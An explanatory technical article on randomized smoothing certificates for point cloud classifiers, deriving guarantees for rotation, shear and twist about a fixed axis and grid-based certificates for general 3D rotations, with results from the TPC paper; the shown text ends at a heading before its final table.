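# Randomized smoothing certificates for rotations of 3D point clouds and for audio and time-series transformations

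## Point clouds, transformations and the smoothing guarantee

Randomized smoothing is a technique for proving that a classifier's answer on a particular input stays the same when that input is altered within a stated range. It runs the original network, called the *base classifier*, on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the majority answer. This majority vote is the *smoothed classifier*, and the proof is a *certificate*. Since the proof uses only the votes, it works for a network of any size or design. The best-known version covers small changes to the individual numbers in an input, such as pixel values. Later versions cover transformations such as rotation, where the natural range is a number of degrees in either direction. Rotations are harder to certify for images, because a rotated image has to be redrawn on its pixel grid. Point clouds have no grid, so the proof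 avoids this complication.

### Point clouds and PointNet

A point cloud is a list of points in space, stored as N rows of three coordinates. Real point clouds come from depth cameras and from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Their points have no particular order, and large parts of an object are often missing, as Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026) point out in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* Much research instead uses synthetic clouds, which a program makes by scattering points over the surface of a computer-aided design (CAD) model. Before the network runs, researchers usually centre each cloud and scale it to fit a ball of radius 1, which removes the object's position and size but keeps its orientation.

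Most later work builds on or is compared with *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016). The order of the rows in a point cloud has no meaning, so a network should give the same answer for all N! orderings of the same N points. PointNet applies the same small network to each point, turning its three coordinates into a longer list of numbers. For each position in that list, it keeps the maximum over all points, which does not depend on their order. A few final layers turn these maxima into a score for each class.

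Qi and colleagues compared taking the maximum over points with three alternatives. The maximum gave 87.1% accuracy, averaging over points gave 83.8%, a recurrent network gave 78.5%, and sorting the points and feeding them to an ordinary network gave 45.0%. The design also tolerates missing data well, since only points that attain some maximum affect the result. Deleting half the points at random lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points.

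Rotation changes nearly every coordinate at once, and the small network's only input is coordinates, so a chair on its side need not produce the same maxima as an upright chair. PointNet contains an alignment module that predicts a matrix and multiplies the coordinates by it, ideally bringing every object to a standard pose. But the module has to learn this from examples, and Qi and colleagues rotated their training objects only about the vertical axis.

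Rotations can easily fool point cloud networks. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) searched for harmful rotations of test objects, favouring ranges of angles that had already worked. With at most ten tries per object, they fooled PointNet and three other networks more than 95% of the time. One example is a rotated traffic cone, which a self-driving car could well encounter. A stronger attack, which used the network's internals and also stretched the object very slightly, still succeeded more than 95% of the time with rotations of no more than 2.81 degrees.

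Training on rotated objects helps, but accuracy can still be lower than it is without rotation. *Triangle-Net* (2020) reports that PointNet reaches 88.5% accuracy when neither training nor test objects are rotated, and 79.1% when both are rotated arbitrarily. Newer networks do better. Chowdhury and colleagues retrained five standard designs with a wide range of rotations and an extra training penalty, after which accuracy barely varied with angle. The best of the five, PointMLP, stayed within 6.7 percentage points of the strongest network with built-in rotation invariance at all 144 combinations of axis and angle tested.

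That is a good result, but the test only used angles ten degrees apart. It doesn't show what happens at the angles in between, and the average can stay flat even if the labels of individual objects change. A certificate covers one object at every angle in a continuous range.

### From votes to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*) proved the guarantee that the later methods adapt. Their version adds *coordinate noise*, which is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, to every number in the input. The procedure for one input x is as follows.

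1. Make a small batch of noisy copies (100 in their experiments), run the base classifier on each, and note the most frequent class. Call it A.
2. Make a fresh and much larger batch (100,000) and count the copies that the base classifier assigns to A.
3. From that count, compute p_A, a lower bound on A's true share of the votes, at a chosen confidence such as 99.9%.
4. If p_A is above one half, return class A and the certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

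The radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The smoothed classifier returns A on every input whose Euclidean distance from x, computed over all the numbers in the input, is less than R.

Step 2 needs a fresh batch because picking the winner and measuring its share on the same votes would tend to overestimate that share. Step 3 is necessary because computing the true share exactly would take infinitely many copies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) restates the method and names the usual tool, the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose k of n votes go to A, and let α be the acceptable chance of error, say 0.001. The bound is the smallest share p at which A would get k or more votes with probability at least α. If the true share were any lower, a count that high would occur less than one time in a thousand. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution,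 so it stays valid for small samples.

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The radius is therefore close to zero when p_A is barely above 0.5, and it grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

Even when all n votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound stays below 1. It equals α^(1/n), the share p for which pⁿ equals α. With α = 0.001, a thousand unanimous votes give a radius of about 2.46σ, and a hundred thousand give about 3.81σ. A hundred times the computation therefore increases the radius by roughly half at best. Seferis and colleagues argue that two or three orders of magnitude fewer samples usually suffice with minimal loss. But by this arithmetic, an input with unanimous votes would lose about a third of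 its radius if the number of copies fell from a hundred thousand to a thousand.

### Why the bound holds

A small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies around it, so it cannot change the vote over those copies much. The main task is to calculate how much the vote can change.

For a fixed shift δ, the votes at x are the base classifier's answers on samples from a Gaussian centred on x, and the votes at x + δ are its answers on samples from the same Gaussian moved by δ. We know only that the base classifier answers A with probability at least p_A under the original Gaussian. The worst case is the classifier that meets this constraint and has the smallest probability of answering A under the moved Gaussian. It answers A on a region holding exactly p_A of the original probability, made up of the points where the moved Gaussian's density is lowest relative to the original's.

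For two Gaussians of equal width, the ratio of the moved density to the original at a point z is proportional to exp(δ·z/σ²). It rises steadily in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it. The opponent's best region is therefore everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis testing, put to a new use. To hold a share p_A of the original Gaussian, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. Moving the centre towards the boundary by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, leaves class A with the share

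Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

and this exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Any real network with the same observed votes does at least as well as the worst-case classifier, so the bound holds for it too. No one can improve the formula without knowing more about the base classifier, because for any shift longer than the bound, the flat-boundary classifier fits the observed votes but the predicted class loses its majority.

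The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the base classifier may still fail on a tiny alteration. The base classifier must classify noisy copies well, or p_A will be low and the certificate small or absent. Cohen and colleagues therefore train it with the same noise.

### Moving the noise from the coordinates to the angle

Coordinate noise is a poor match for rotation because the certified radius has to cover every way of moving the points by that distance, and nearly all of these look nothing like a rotation. If a cloud of 64 points, each half a unit from the axis, is turned by 10 degrees, every point moves about 0.087 units, and the distance over the whole cloud is √64 × 0.087, or about 0.70. In *TPC*, Chu, Li and Li (2022) tested coordinate noise on clouds of this size and certified 70.8% of test objects at a radius of 0.1, about a seventh of the distance produced by the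 10-degree turn.

The alternative is *parameter noise*. Write φ(x, z) for the cloud x after a transformation with parameter z, for instance a turn about the vertical axis by the angle z. Instead of jittering coordinates, the smoothed classifier draws random angles ε from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, turns the whole cloud by each, and takes the vote of the base classifier h on the results. Suppose an attacker has already turned the cloud by α. Each vote is then

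h( φ( φ(x, α), ε ) )

 = h( φ( x, α + ε ) ), where α + ε is Gaussian with centre α.

The step between the two lines is the crux. It holds only if "transform the input, then apply the random transformation" gives the same cloud as "apply one random transformation to the untouched input, with the noise centred on α instead of 0". When it does, the attack amounts to a shift of a Gaussian, and the argument of Cohen and colleagues carries over. The object x stays fixed, the angle z plays the part of the input, and the function sending z to h(φ(x, z)) plays the part of the base classifier. That function may be as irregular as it likes, because the theorem assumes nothing about it. The certificate covers every turn with

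|α| < σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ is 20 degrees and p_A is 0.9, the certified radius is 25.6 degrees. The number of points appears nowhere in the formula.

If the equality fails, the proof fails at its first step. The doubly transformed clouds may then fall outside the family of clouds sampled for the vote, and the votes already counted provide no information about them.

### Additive, composable and non-composable families

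Chu and colleagues sort transformations by how well they satisfy the equality. A family is *additive* if

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, α + β)

for every input and every pair of parameters. Turning a cloud by 10 degrees about the vertical axis and then by 20 degrees about the same axis is a turn by 30. Additive families get the simple radius above.

A family is *composable* if two steps always equal some single step of the same family, so that

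φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β)),

where γ_α is a rule for combining parameters. (Technically it must be one-to-one and smooth, with a Jacobian that never vanishes, so that a probability density can pass through it.) Enlarging an object by 10% twice enlarges it by 21%, which is still an enlargement but not one of 20%. Every additive family is composable, with addition as the rule. Rotation about arbitrary axes is composable without being additive, since the order of the turns matters. The Neyman–Pearson argument still applies in principle, but it must compare the original noise ε with the distorted noise γ_α(ε), and for general rotations Chu and colleagues found that distribution too unwieldy to use.

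Other families, such as tapering, are not composable. Tapering narrows an object progressively along its length, and two tapers in a row produce a squared term that no single taper contains. For these families, Chu and colleagues go back to coordinate noise. They certify many sampled parameters separately and then bound the *covering gap*, the largest distance between an arbitrarily transformed input and the nearest one they tested.

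An image stores values only at grid positions. After a rotation, most of those positions fall between the old pixels, so a program must estimate the values there. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 requires estimating twice, and the result differs from a single rotation by 30. This difference is the resampling error, and the certificate must account for it. A point cloud stores the positions themselves, so rotating it means multiplying each row of coordinates by a matrix. The matrices for 10 and 20 degrees about the same axis multiply to the matrix for 30, up to rounding error. Qi and colleagues noted in 2016, in the context of alignment inside a network, that images require sampling and interpolation while points require only a matrix.

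This exactness applies only to the recorded list of points. If a real object turns in front of a sensor, the laser hits different parts of its surface, so the new scan is not simply a rotated copy of the old one.

### Datasets and certified accuracy

Most of the experiments use ModelNet40, a benchmark of 12,311 CAD models in 40 categories, 2,468 of them for testing. The models come from the ModelNet collection, which Wu, Song and colleagues (2014, *3D ShapeNets*) assembled from online model libraries. ScanObjectNN (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019, *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*) contains 2,902 objects in 15 categories, cut from scans of real rooms. Many of these objects are partly hidden or cluttered with background. ShapeNet is another CAD collection. Its part-labelled portion, 16,881 shapes in 16 categories, is used for part segmentation, where the network labels every point (chair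 leg, cup handle) instead of the whole object.

The standard score, *certified accuracy* at a given radius, is the share of test objects that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least that large. Abstentions count as failures, and so do wrong answers, even stable ones. Some papers report a *certified ratio*, which is higher because it counts all stable answers, including wrong ones. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, and with sampled votes it drops to zero at the radius certified by a unanimous vote, about 3.81σ for a hundred thousand copies at 99.9% confidence. A larger σ raises that limit but makes the altered copies harder to classify, so a smoothed classifier that certifies large radii tends to certify fewer objects at small ones.

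## Rotation, shear and twist along one fixed axis

Rotating an object about a vertical line, shearing it sideways or twisting it along that line leaves every point at the same height. This makes all three families additive, so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) holds for them without approximation. Chu and colleagues call them z-rotation, z-shear and z-twist, after the coordinate that stays fixed. Any line through the centre can become the z-axis if the coordinates are relabelled, but the axis must be fixed in advance. The certificate does not cover even a small rotation about a different axis.

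### Why the parameters add

Each transformation acts on every point (x, y, z) separately.

Rotation by θ: (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z)

Shear by (θ₁, θ₂): (x + θ₁z, y + θ₂z, z)

Twist by θ: (x cos(θz) − y sin(θz), x sin(θz) + y cos(θz), z)

Shear slides each horizontal slice sideways in proportion to its height. A shear of 0.2 makes an upright pole lean by about 11 degrees. Twist turns each slice by θ times its height, so θ is an angle per unit of height. A twist of 20 degrees turns the slice at height 0.5 by 10 degrees and the slice at height −0.5 by 10 degrees the other way.

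A point can be described by its distance from the axis, its angle a around the axis and its height z. Rotating by α and then by β changes a to a + α and then to a + α + β, so the rotation angles add. A twist by α changes a to a + αz, and a second twist by β gives a + (α + β)z because the first twist leaves z unchanged. Two shears change the first coordinate from x to x + α₁z and then to x + (α₁ + β₁)z, and the second coordinate changes in the same way. If the first twist or shear changed z, the second would multiply its parameter by a different height, and the parameters would no longer add.

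The argument assumes that the attacker transforms a cloud that is already centred and scaled, and that nothing else changes the cloud before the random copies are made, so the order of operations matters in practice. For rotation, the argument still holds if a program centres and scales the cloud again after the attack, because a turn about an axis through the centre leaves the centre and all distances from it unchanged. A twist usually moves the centre sideways. If a program then recentres the cloud, the random twists turn it about a different line from the attacker's twist, and the angles no longer add.

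### One parameter, or several with different noise

Rotation and twist have one parameter each, and the certificate covers every α with |α| < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Shear has two. With noise of the same width σ on both, it covers every pair with

√(α₁² + α₂²) < σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

which is a disc, so a lean of the certified size is safe in every horizontal direction.

Parameters of different kinds need different amounts of noise. Suppose parameter i has noise of width σᵢ. Dividing each parameter by its own σᵢ turns the noise into a standard Gaussian, and the rescaled parameters still add. The general certificate is therefore

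√( (α₁/σ₁)² + … + (α_m/σ_m)² ) < ½ ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share of the votes. Chu and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, the largest value it could have, and the right-hand side becomes Φ⁻¹(p_A). (Their separate formula for twist with rotation has an extra factor σ on the right. This looks like a slip, since that case has two noise widths, σ₁ and σ₂, and no plain σ.)

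One certificate can cover both twist and rotation because their parameters add when the transformations are composed. A rotation by θ with a twist by α turns the slice at height z by θ + αz, so two such pairs turn it by (θ₁ + θ₂) + (α₁ + α₂)z. Suppose the noise is 30 degrees for twist and 5 degrees for rotation, and an attacker may twist by up to 50 degrees and rotate by up to 5. In the worst case the attacker uses both in full, and the left-hand side is √((50/30)² + (5/5)²), or about 1.94. The certificate then requires p_A to exceed 0.974, compared with 0.952 for the twist alone.

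The family that combines shear and rotation is composable, but it isn't additive because the order matters. An object sheared to lean north and then rotated a quarter turn leans east or west, whereas an object rotated first and then sheared to lean north still leans north.

### How wide the noise has to be

For additive transformations, Chu and colleagues draw 1,000 random copies of each object and accept a failure probability of 0.001. A unanimous vote then gives a p_A of about 0.9931 and a radius of about 2.46σ, the most that any network can reach with this many copies. With noise of σ = 30 degrees, this certifies rotations of up to about 74 degrees. If 10 of the 1,000 votes differ, p_A falls to about 0.976 and the certified radius to about 59 degrees.

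A certificate for ±180 degrees covers every turn about the axis. Even with a unanimous vote, it needs σ to be at least 180/2.46, or about 73 degrees. Noise this wide covers the whole circle, but orientations opposite the original come up about a tenth as often as those close to it. At σ = 180 degrees the difference is only about 3%, so the vote is nearly a uniform average over the circle.

If the random angle were perfectly uniform, a rotated cloud would produce exactly the same mixture of copies as the original. The smoothed classifier would then give the same answer at every angle, and the guarantee would need no radius. That answer would be correct only if the base classifier recognised the object from enough directions to win the vote. The formula already shows the requirement easing as σ grows, since certifying ±180 degrees takes a unanimous vote at σ = 73 degrees but a p_A of only 0.84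 at σ = 180 degrees.

Unlike rotation, twist isn't periodic. A twist of 360 degrees per unit of height returns the slices at heights −1, 0 and 1 to where they started, but not most of the others. Wider noise therefore keeps producing more distorted shapes. At σ = 73 degrees, about one random copy in twenty has a twist of more than 143 degrees. A certificate for ±180 degrees doesn't cover every possible twist.

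### Training the base classifier

Chu and colleagues train a base classifier for each transformation on randomly transformed copies of the training objects (data augmentation). They add *consistency regularization*, which penalizes predictions that vary between copies of the same object. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, developed a simple form of this penalty for images with pixel noise.

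1. Draw m random angles and turn the training object by each.
2. Compute the network's class probabilities for each copy, F₁ to F_m, and their average F̄.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the average over the copies of CE(Fᵢ, y) + λ CE(Fᵢ, F̄).

CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. The first term compares each prediction with the correct label y, the second compares it with the average prediction, and λ weights the second. Jeong and Shin found that two copies per object were enough. One copy would not work because its prediction would be the same as the average.

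If a network gives the same output on every copy, the vote is unanimous and the radius is as large as the number of samples allows. The network doesn't have to be confident, since a copy labeled "chair" with 60% confidence counts as much as one labeled with 99%. In one example, Jeong and Shin added 10,000 different noise samples to an image of a handwritten digit. The network trained with the penalty was less confident than the one trained on noisy copies alone, but its confidence varied less.

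An older method, stability training, compares each noisy prediction with the prediction on the clean input, so the network must also do well on the clean input, even though the smoothed classifier doesn't use that prediction. Jeong and Shin certified significantly more robustness by comparing each noisy prediction with the average noisy prediction instead. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one of their networks was also more robust than networks trained with the other methods they tested, and it trained 2.7 times faster.

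It's unclear how much the penalty helps with point clouds, because Chu and colleagues report no results without it. Chowdhury and colleagues made a related comparison, but they measured ordinary accuracy and used a penalty that pulls the network's internal representation of an altered cloud towards that of the clean one. The gains came from training on altered copies, which also reduced accuracy on other kinds of corruption, and the penalty mainly limited that loss.

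The same experiments showed that training against one kind of alteration doesn't carry over to the others. This is a reason for caution with TPC's results, because each transformation has its own training and random copies. The figures for rotation, shear and twist therefore describe different smoothed classifiers. A user who wanted protection against all three would need one classifier with a certificate for the combination.

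### Results for whole objects

Chu and colleagues tested a PointNet on a random subset of the ModelNet40 test set, using 64 points per object. The table gives percentages of test objects. The certified ratio counts stable predictions even when they are wrong.

| Transformation | Range | Certified accuracy | Certified ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±20° | 84.2 | 99.0 |
| Rotation | ±60° | 83.8 | 98.1 |
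| Rotation | ±180° | 81.3 | 95.2 |
| Shear | 0.03 | 83.4 | 98.6 |
| Shear | 0.1 | 82.2 | 97.1 |
| Shear | 0.2 | 77.7 | 91.8 |
| Twist | ±20° | 83.8 | 100.0 |
| Twist | ±60° | 80.1 | 95.6 |
| Twist | ±180° | 64.3 | 77.5 |
| Twist with rotation | ±20°, ±1° | 78.9 | 96.5 |
| Twist with rotation | ±20°, ±5° | 78.5 | 96.0 |
| Twist with rotation | ±50°, ±5° | 76.9 | 95.0 |

Extending the rotation certificate from 20 degrees to the whole circle lowers certified accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. At ±180 degrees, 4.8% of objects have no certificate, while 13.9% are certified for the wrong class. The second group is the larger problem, and better certificates can't fix it. In every row of the table, between 13% and 18% of objects have a stable wrong answer.

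Twist follows the same pattern up to 60 degrees. At ±180 degrees, 22.5% of objects have no certificate, as one might expect when many of the random copies are badly distorted. These are still strong results. Shear is linear in its parameters, so a verifier that encloses each transformation between linear bounds can represent it exactly. But 3DCertify, a deterministic verifier of this kind from *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz et al., 2021), certifies only 59.8% of objects at a shear of 0.03.

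Certification is also quick. Chu and colleagues process the random copies in batches and report average times of 3.12 milliseconds per object for rotation, 3.46 for shear, 3.76 for twist and 5.34 for twist with rotation.

They then replaced PointNet with CurveNet, a more elaborate network that gathers information along chains of neighbouring points. Certified accuracy rose from 81.3% to 85.4% for rotation within 180 degrees, from 77.7% to 87.8% for shear within 0.2, and from 64.3% to 86.2% for twist within 180 degrees. The formula for the radius is the same for both networks, so PointNet's poor result on large twists came from its votes. A likely reason is that a twist keeps close neighbours fairly close together, which helps CurveNet, whereas PointNet processes each point alone before it takes the maxima. The two networks may also have received different numbers of points, since Chu and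 colleagues don't say how many CurveNet received.

### Part segmentation

Part segmentation needs a separate vote for each point. Rotating a point cloud does not change the order of its rows, so row 17 describes the same spot on the chair in every random copy, and a program can count the labels that row receives. The additive certificate then applies to each point separately. With images, the program would first have to rotate the labels back, because each pixel position shows a different part of the scene after the rotation.

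Chu and colleagues trained the segmentation version of PointNet on ShapeNet, again with 64 points per object. They certified the correct label for 87.8% of points under rotations within 5 degrees, 86.1% within 10 degrees and 70.8% over the whole circle. They certified 86.1% under shear within 0.2 and 74.5% under twist within 180 degrees. Fewer points were certified under full rotation than under twist, the opposite of the result for whole objects. They don't explain this. A possible reason is that a twist hardly moves points near mid-height, while a rotation moves every point that isn't close to the axis.

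These percentages are somewhat pessimistic. A point counts as certified only if its label stays correct at every angle in the range, but an attacker must choose one angle for the whole cloud, and an angle that makes one point's label wrong may leave others correct. Accuracy at the worst single angle is therefore at least as high as the certified figure.

Certifying more labels also raises the risk that at least one certificate is false. If each of 64 points has a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, that overall risk could be as high as 6.4%. This hardly affects an average over points, but it matters to anyone who relies on all of an object's labels together. Chu and colleagues mention no correction for it.

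The simplest certificate for a whole labelling uses the smallest radius among its points. As *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation* (2024) explains for image pixels, a single unstable point can then shrink the radius to almost nothing or leave the whole input without a certificate. Fischer, Baader and Vechev avoid this with SegCertify, in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021).

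1. Choose a threshold τ above one half, the same for every point.
2. Use a small batch of random copies to find each point's most frequent label.
3. Use a fresh batch to test, for each point, whether that label's true share of the votes exceeds τ.
4. Correct for the number of tests. Keep the labels that pass and abstain on the other points.

All the labels that pass have the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), and with the stated confidence, all of them are stable within it. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable risk α equally among the N tests. Holm's correction is less strict. It ranks the tests from strongest evidence to weakest, tests the strongest at level α/N, the next at α/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. Both corrections remain valid when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because every point's votes come from the same random copies.

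The correction reduces the radius only slightly when the votes are lopsided. With 1,000 unanimous votes, dividing a risk of 0.001 among 64 points lowers the largest possible radius from 2.46σ to 2.29σ. Dividing it among a million labels would still leave 2.04σ. The fixed threshold can reduce the radius much more. If τ is 0.75, every certified point gets a radius of about 0.67σ, even those with unanimous votes.

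*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) improves on SegCertify for images by combining it with diffusion models, which can remove much of the pixel noise before the network labels the image. This wouldn't help with random rotations, because a rotated point cloud has no noise to remove.

SegCertify also works for point clouds, but Chu and colleagues describe its certificates there as covering only small coordinate changes and rotation about a fixed axis.

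Drawing three random angles, one for each coordinate axis, wouldn't extend the additive theorem to every rotation, because turns about different axes don't add. Suppose a program makes its random turns in the order x, y, z. If an attacker has already turned the cloud about x, the angle of that turn adds to the program's random angle about x, as the theorem requires. But if the attacker has turned it about y, the program's random turn about x comes between the two turns about y, so they don't combine into one.

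## Rotation about any axis

SO(3) is the set of all rotations of space about a fixed centre. By Euler's rotation theorem, two rotations in a row equal a single rotation, and applying both to a point cloud causes no resampling error. For rotations about one axis, this exact composition gives a certificate directly because the angles add. Angles about different axes don't add, so Chu and colleagues return to coordinate noise for general rotations, and the certificate takes far more computation.

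### Rotations compose but do not add

A rotation has an axis, given by a unit vector k, and an angle θ. Rotating by θ₁ about k₁ and then by θ₂ about k₂ gives one rotation, whose angle θ₃ satisfies

cos(θ₃/2) = cos(θ₁/2) cos(θ₂/2) − sin(θ₁/2) sin(θ₂/2) (k₁·k₂).

Its axis points along

sin(θ₁/2) cos(θ₂/2) k₁ + cos(θ₁/2) sin(θ₂/2) k₂ + sin(θ₁/2) sin(θ₂/2) (k₂ × k₁).

If the two axes coincide, the cross product k₂ × k₁ is zero and the first formula reduces to θ₃ = θ₁ + θ₂. Otherwise the cross product tilts the new axis out of the plane of the old ones. Swapping the order of the rotations flips the sign of the cross product, which changes the new axis.

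For a rotation of 10 degrees about the x-axis followed by one of 10 degrees about the y-axis, the formulas give a single rotation of about 14.1 degrees, with its axis 3.5 degrees below the xy-plane. In the opposite order, the angle is the same but the axis is 3.5 degrees above the plane. The two final poses differ by a rotation of about 1.7 degrees.

At this size the parameters almost add. If each rotation is drawn as an arrow along its axis, with a length equal to its angle, adding the two arrows gives 14.1 degrees about the horizontal diagonal, which is within a degree of the right answer. But the error grows roughly with the product of the two angles, and the approximation is useless for quarter turns. A 90-degree turn about x takes the top of an upright chair from (0, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 0), which is on the y-axis, so a turn about y then leaves it there. If the turn about y comes first,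 the top goes to (1, 0, 0), on the x-axis, and the turn about x leaves it there. The chair's two final poses differ by a 120-degree rotation.

### What an attack does to random rotations

Suppose a smoothed classifier draws random rotations ε, and an attacker has already rotated the cloud by α. The base classifier then receives the original cloud under the combined rotation γ_α(ε), which the two formulas above describe. With a single axis, the attack shifts the bell curve of random angles by α without changing its shape. In SO(3), the attack moves arrows by different amounts depending on their direction, so it both shifts and distorts a Gaussian distribution of arrows. Chu and colleagues call the result "a bizarre distribution" and conclude that they can't apply their theorem for composable transformations directly.

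Cohen and colleagues state the Neyman–Pearson lemma for any two densities, not just Gaussians. With two Gaussians of equal width, the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary, and Φ gives class A's share of the votes before and after the attack. For the bent distribution, the boundary is curved and changes with the attack, so one would have to compute the shares numerically for every rotation in the range.

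### Covering the range with a grid

For general rotations, Chu and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate instead of randomly rotating the cloud. A single certificate from this noise covers too small a change to be useful, since a 10-degree rotation can move a cloud of 64 points by up to 1.4 units. They therefore cover the range of rotations with many small certificates.

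They take the general theorem from earlier work on images by Li and colleagues. It applies to any transformation φ(x, z), composable or not.

1. Choose a grid of parameters z₁, z₂, … spread over the range.
2. Transform the cloud by each z_j, make noisy copies of the result and take the vote. If p_j is the lower bound on class A's share, the certified radius there is σΦ⁻¹(p_j).
3. Bound the covering gap, which is the largest distance from any transformed cloud φ(x, z) to the nearest tested cloud φ(x, z_j).
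4. If A wins every vote and the covering gap is less than the smallest certified radius, the smoothed classifier returns A over the whole range.

The proof is that every transformed cloud is close enough to a tested cloud to fall under that cloud's certificate. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) similarly describes earlier image methods as reducing a transformation to many balls.

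The hard step is bounding the covering gap, and here exact composition helps after all. A rotation by θ radians moves a point p along an arc of a circle around the axis. The circle's radius is at most ‖p‖, the point's distance from the centre, so the point moves by at most θ‖p‖. Squaring these distances, adding them over all the points and taking the square root shows that the whole cloud moves by at most

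θ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared coordinates.

The next step compares the cloud x rotated by an arbitrary z with x rotated by a nearby grid rotation z_j. Undoing z_j on both rotated clouds doesn't change the distance between them. The second cloud returns to x, and the first becomes x under a single rotation by some angle θ′. The distance between the two clouds is therefore at most θ′‖x‖. This step would fail for images because undoing a rotation would add resampling error.

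It remains to bound θ′. Suppose the angles of z and z_j differ by at most δ, their axes are at most ε apart, and neither angle exceeds R. (Here ε is an angle between axes, no longer a random rotation.) The composition formula, with the usual inequalities for sine and cosine, gives

cos(θ′/2) ≥ 1 − δ²/4 − ε²R²/8,

and therefore

θ′ ≤ π √(δ²/4 + ε²R²/8).

This leads to Chu and colleagues' Theorem 2. Suppose that for every axis and every angle up to R, the grid contains a rotation with an axis within ε and an angle within δ. If A wins the vote at every grid rotation, and

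σΦ⁻¹(p_j) ≥ π √(δ²/4 + ε²R²/8) ‖x‖ for every j,

then the smoothed classifier returns A for every rotation by less than R, about any axis. (This form again takes the runner-up's share to be 1 − p_j.)

The published theorem states the condition on the axes as ⟨k, k_j⟩ < ε. Here ⟨k, k_j⟩ must mean the angle between the axes, because the proof takes its cosine. These brackets normally denote an inner product, but then the condition would require a grid axis roughly perpendicular to the attacker's, or even opposite to it, which makes no sense.

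### How much the grid costs

To build the grid, Chu and colleagues choose a number M, spread about 4πM² axes evenly over the sphere, and combine each axis with M angles between 0 and R. That makes about 4πM³ rotations. It guarantees ε = √2/(2M) and δ = R/(2M), and the bound on the covering gap becomes

√2 π R ‖x‖ / (4M).

For a cloud of 64 points in a ball of radius 1, ‖x‖ is at most 8, and it equals 8 only if every point lies on the surface of the ball. With R = 10 degrees (0.175 radians) and M = 10, the bound on the gap is about 0.155, roughly a ninth of the 1.4 units that a single certificate would have to cover. The grid has about 12,600 rotations, compared with 1,000 for rotation about a fixed axis. Chu and colleagues test each grid parameter with 10,000 noisy copies, so one object would take about 126 million runs of the base classifier.

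The certificate is valid only if all 12,600 lower bounds are correct. To keep the total risk of an error at 0.1%, Chu and colleagues use Bonferroni's correction, which allows each bound a risk of about 8 in 100 million. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the correction lowers the largest certified radius only from 3.20σ to 2.94σ.

Chu and colleagues don't give the M or σ they used for general rotations. The table shows the trade-off for rotations of up to 10 degrees, assuming ‖x‖ is 8 and σ is 0.1. Noise with this σ typically moves each coordinate by about a tenth of the ball's radius.

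| M | Grid rotations | Network runs | Bound on covering gap | p_j needed at every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,600 | 16 million | 0.310 | out of reach |
| 10 | 12,600 | 126 million | 0.155 | 94% |
| 20 | 101,000 | 1.0 billion | 0.078 | 78% |
| 40 | 804,000 | 8.0 billion | 0.039 | 65% |

Halving the gap requires eight times as many grid rotations because a rotation has three parameters. More noise would allow a coarser grid, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. The number of grid rotations also grows steeply with the range. Keeping the gap at 0.155 for every possible rotation, up to 180 degrees, would require M = 180 and about 73 million grid rotations.

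Some of this computation is avoidable. For small grid spacings, θ′ is at most about √(δ² + ε²R²), which gives a gap of 0.121 in the example with M = 10. Chu and colleagues' code uses a sharper inequality than their theorem and gets about 0.140. The grid also repeats the full set of axes at every angle, although rotations by tiny angles are nearly the same whatever their axis. Spacing the arrows evenly in a cubic lattice would achieve the same true gap with fewer than half as many rotations.

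The number of points also matters here, unlike with a fixed axis. A cloud of 1,024 points can have a ‖x‖ of 32, and keeping the gap at 0.155 would then take 64 times as many rotations as for 64 points. Larger clouds tolerate coordinate noise better, but this probably doesn't make up for the larger gap. At a radius of 0.1, Chu and colleagues certified 61.9% of objects with 16 points, 70.8% with 64 and 77.3% with 256. But going from 64 points to 256 doubles the largest possible ‖x‖, so the result for 256 points at 0.1 should be compared with the 82.2% they certified for 64 points at 0.05. They report general rotations only for 64 points.

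Their average "inference time" of 9.56 milliseconds per object for rotations of up to 15 degrees is puzzling. At their reported speed for fixed-axis rotation, 1,000 copies in 3.12 milliseconds, 126 million runs would take six and a half minutes. Their time for tapering is slightly longer, at 10.61 milliseconds, even though tapering has one parameter and should need a far smaller grid. The most likely explanation is that 9.56 milliseconds is the time for one vote on one cloud. If so, a prediction would take 9.56 milliseconds, but a certificate with M = 10 would take about two minutes.

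### What the grid certifies

The table gives Chu and colleagues' results as percentages of ModelNet40 test objects, again for a PointNet with 64 points per object.

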